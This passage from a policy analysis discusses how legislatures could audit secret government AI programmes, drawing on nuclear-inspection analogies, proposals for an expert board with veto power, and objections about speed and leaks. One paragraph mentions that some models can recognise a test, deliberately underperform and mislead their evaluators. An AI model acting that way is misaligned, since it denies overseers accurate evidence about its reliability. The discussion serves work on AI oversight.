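| Interviews | Staff may reveal more than the question requires | Several people give the same rehearsed answer | Tried by nuclear inspectors; inferred for secret AI work |
| Substitute evidence | Many pass-or-fail answers can add up to a secret | The substitutes answer an easier question | Tried in nuclear inspections; inferred for AI |
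| Deadlines | Hurried reviewers may release too much | Most requests end in silence | Some laws set deadlines; treating silence as refusal is an inference |
| Refusal log | It points to the most sensitive parts of the programme | It stays empty while the audit runs late | Pentagon staff must record refusals to GAO; a shared log is an inference |
| Arbiter | A few more people can see everything | The arbiter never rules against the agency | Inferred |
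| Public statement | The figures may hint at the programme's size | It stays in use after the model has changed | METR published one about redactions; inferred for secret AI |

### Where the comparison with weapons and treaties fails

Many of these terms come from weapons inspections and are weaker when applied to AI models, partly because models change faster than weapons. A warhead changes little in three months, but AI companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, so a year-long audit could span three of them. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to go out of date fastest and audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, to stay current longest. Auditors with little time might therefore start with the approval process and examine a model only when it enters service.

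Models are also easy to copy. A warhead is a single object, so inspectors can seal its container and track it from place to place. A matching hash proves that one machine runs the tested model, but another machine may be running something else. But copying also lets auditors experiment on an identical model without taking the original out of service.

The most serious difference is that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone measures it. Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can prove a model reliable. Evaluators can only look for signs that it is unreliable, much as a background check looks for reasons to distrust a person. The arbiter's random choice of claims would not help, because the model could mislead whoever tested any of them. Auditors might find what the test missed in training records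 and logs from real use.

Treaties also depend on reciprocity. A state may let inspectors in because its rival must do the same, but the audited agency gets no such benefit. The legislature therefore has to supply the incentive, most obviously through the budget. The legislature has one advantage over a treaty body, which is that its auditors can hold clearances.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn other secrets. The agency in the invented case could put the programme's computers in a separate building, which would remove one reason to keep auditors out.

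### Proposals that go further

Hastings-Woodhouse would consider this draft too weak for a government project to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could approve or forbid the training of large new models and some uses of finished ones. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

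The draft gives auditors access but no such veto. Even if they showed that a claim was false, the agency could still use the model. Separating auditing from approval has some merit, because auditors who had approved a training run might be reluctant to criticise it later. But if a model could cause a catastrophe before the legislature read the report, an audit would be too slow, and somebody would need the power to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal suits that case better, though no such board exists and she acknowledges it is hard to define who would be qualified to sit on it.

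The draft comes closer to meeting the proposals in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government AI in general. The paper proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" and set up internal units to check it, with GAO and inspectors general providing external audits. The draft's inventory and records clauses would supply much of what such a file needs. The paper also proposes a central body to concentrate on the AI systems that matter most, but the draft does not include one. Without it, an audit office with few cleared experts could assign them to a minor programme just because that programme's managers cooperated.

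### Speed and leaks

The strongest objection to these terms is that they would delay urgent military work and increase the risk of leaks. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reported, and its leaders believe rivals are moving quickly. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said the government should stay informed while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk. If every new version needed an auditor's approval, officers might have to use an inferior model in a crisis.

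Hardly any of the clauses would delay the use of a finished model. Before a new version enters service, the company must add it to the list and compute a hash, which should take hours at most. The rest of the audit can continue while officers use the model. Only the bar on spending could stop the programme, and the agency could avoid that by obeying the arbiter or getting a written decision from the head of the department.

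Secret channels can also be fast. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified CIA review of a system for sending urgent warnings to the White House. In its first year, the system cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

The objection about leaks is harder to answer. POGO's *Championing Responsible National Security Policy* estimates that 1.2 million executive-branch employees and contractors hold top secret clearances, so a few more auditors would barely change the total. But very few of them can enter any one special access programme. Auditors would also see many of the programme's most sensitive parts together, which most of its own staff never do. Fear of leaks might itself make AI developers work faster to stay ahead of rivals, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

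This matters more in a small programme. Six auditors and two people in the arbiter's office would add 2 per cent to a programme where 400 people, including the company's engineers, already work on the model, but 40 per cent to a programme of 20. For a programme that small, the legislature could reasonably accept a smaller audit, in which the arbiter and one colleague examined the claims themselves and reported to the legislature's cleared members.
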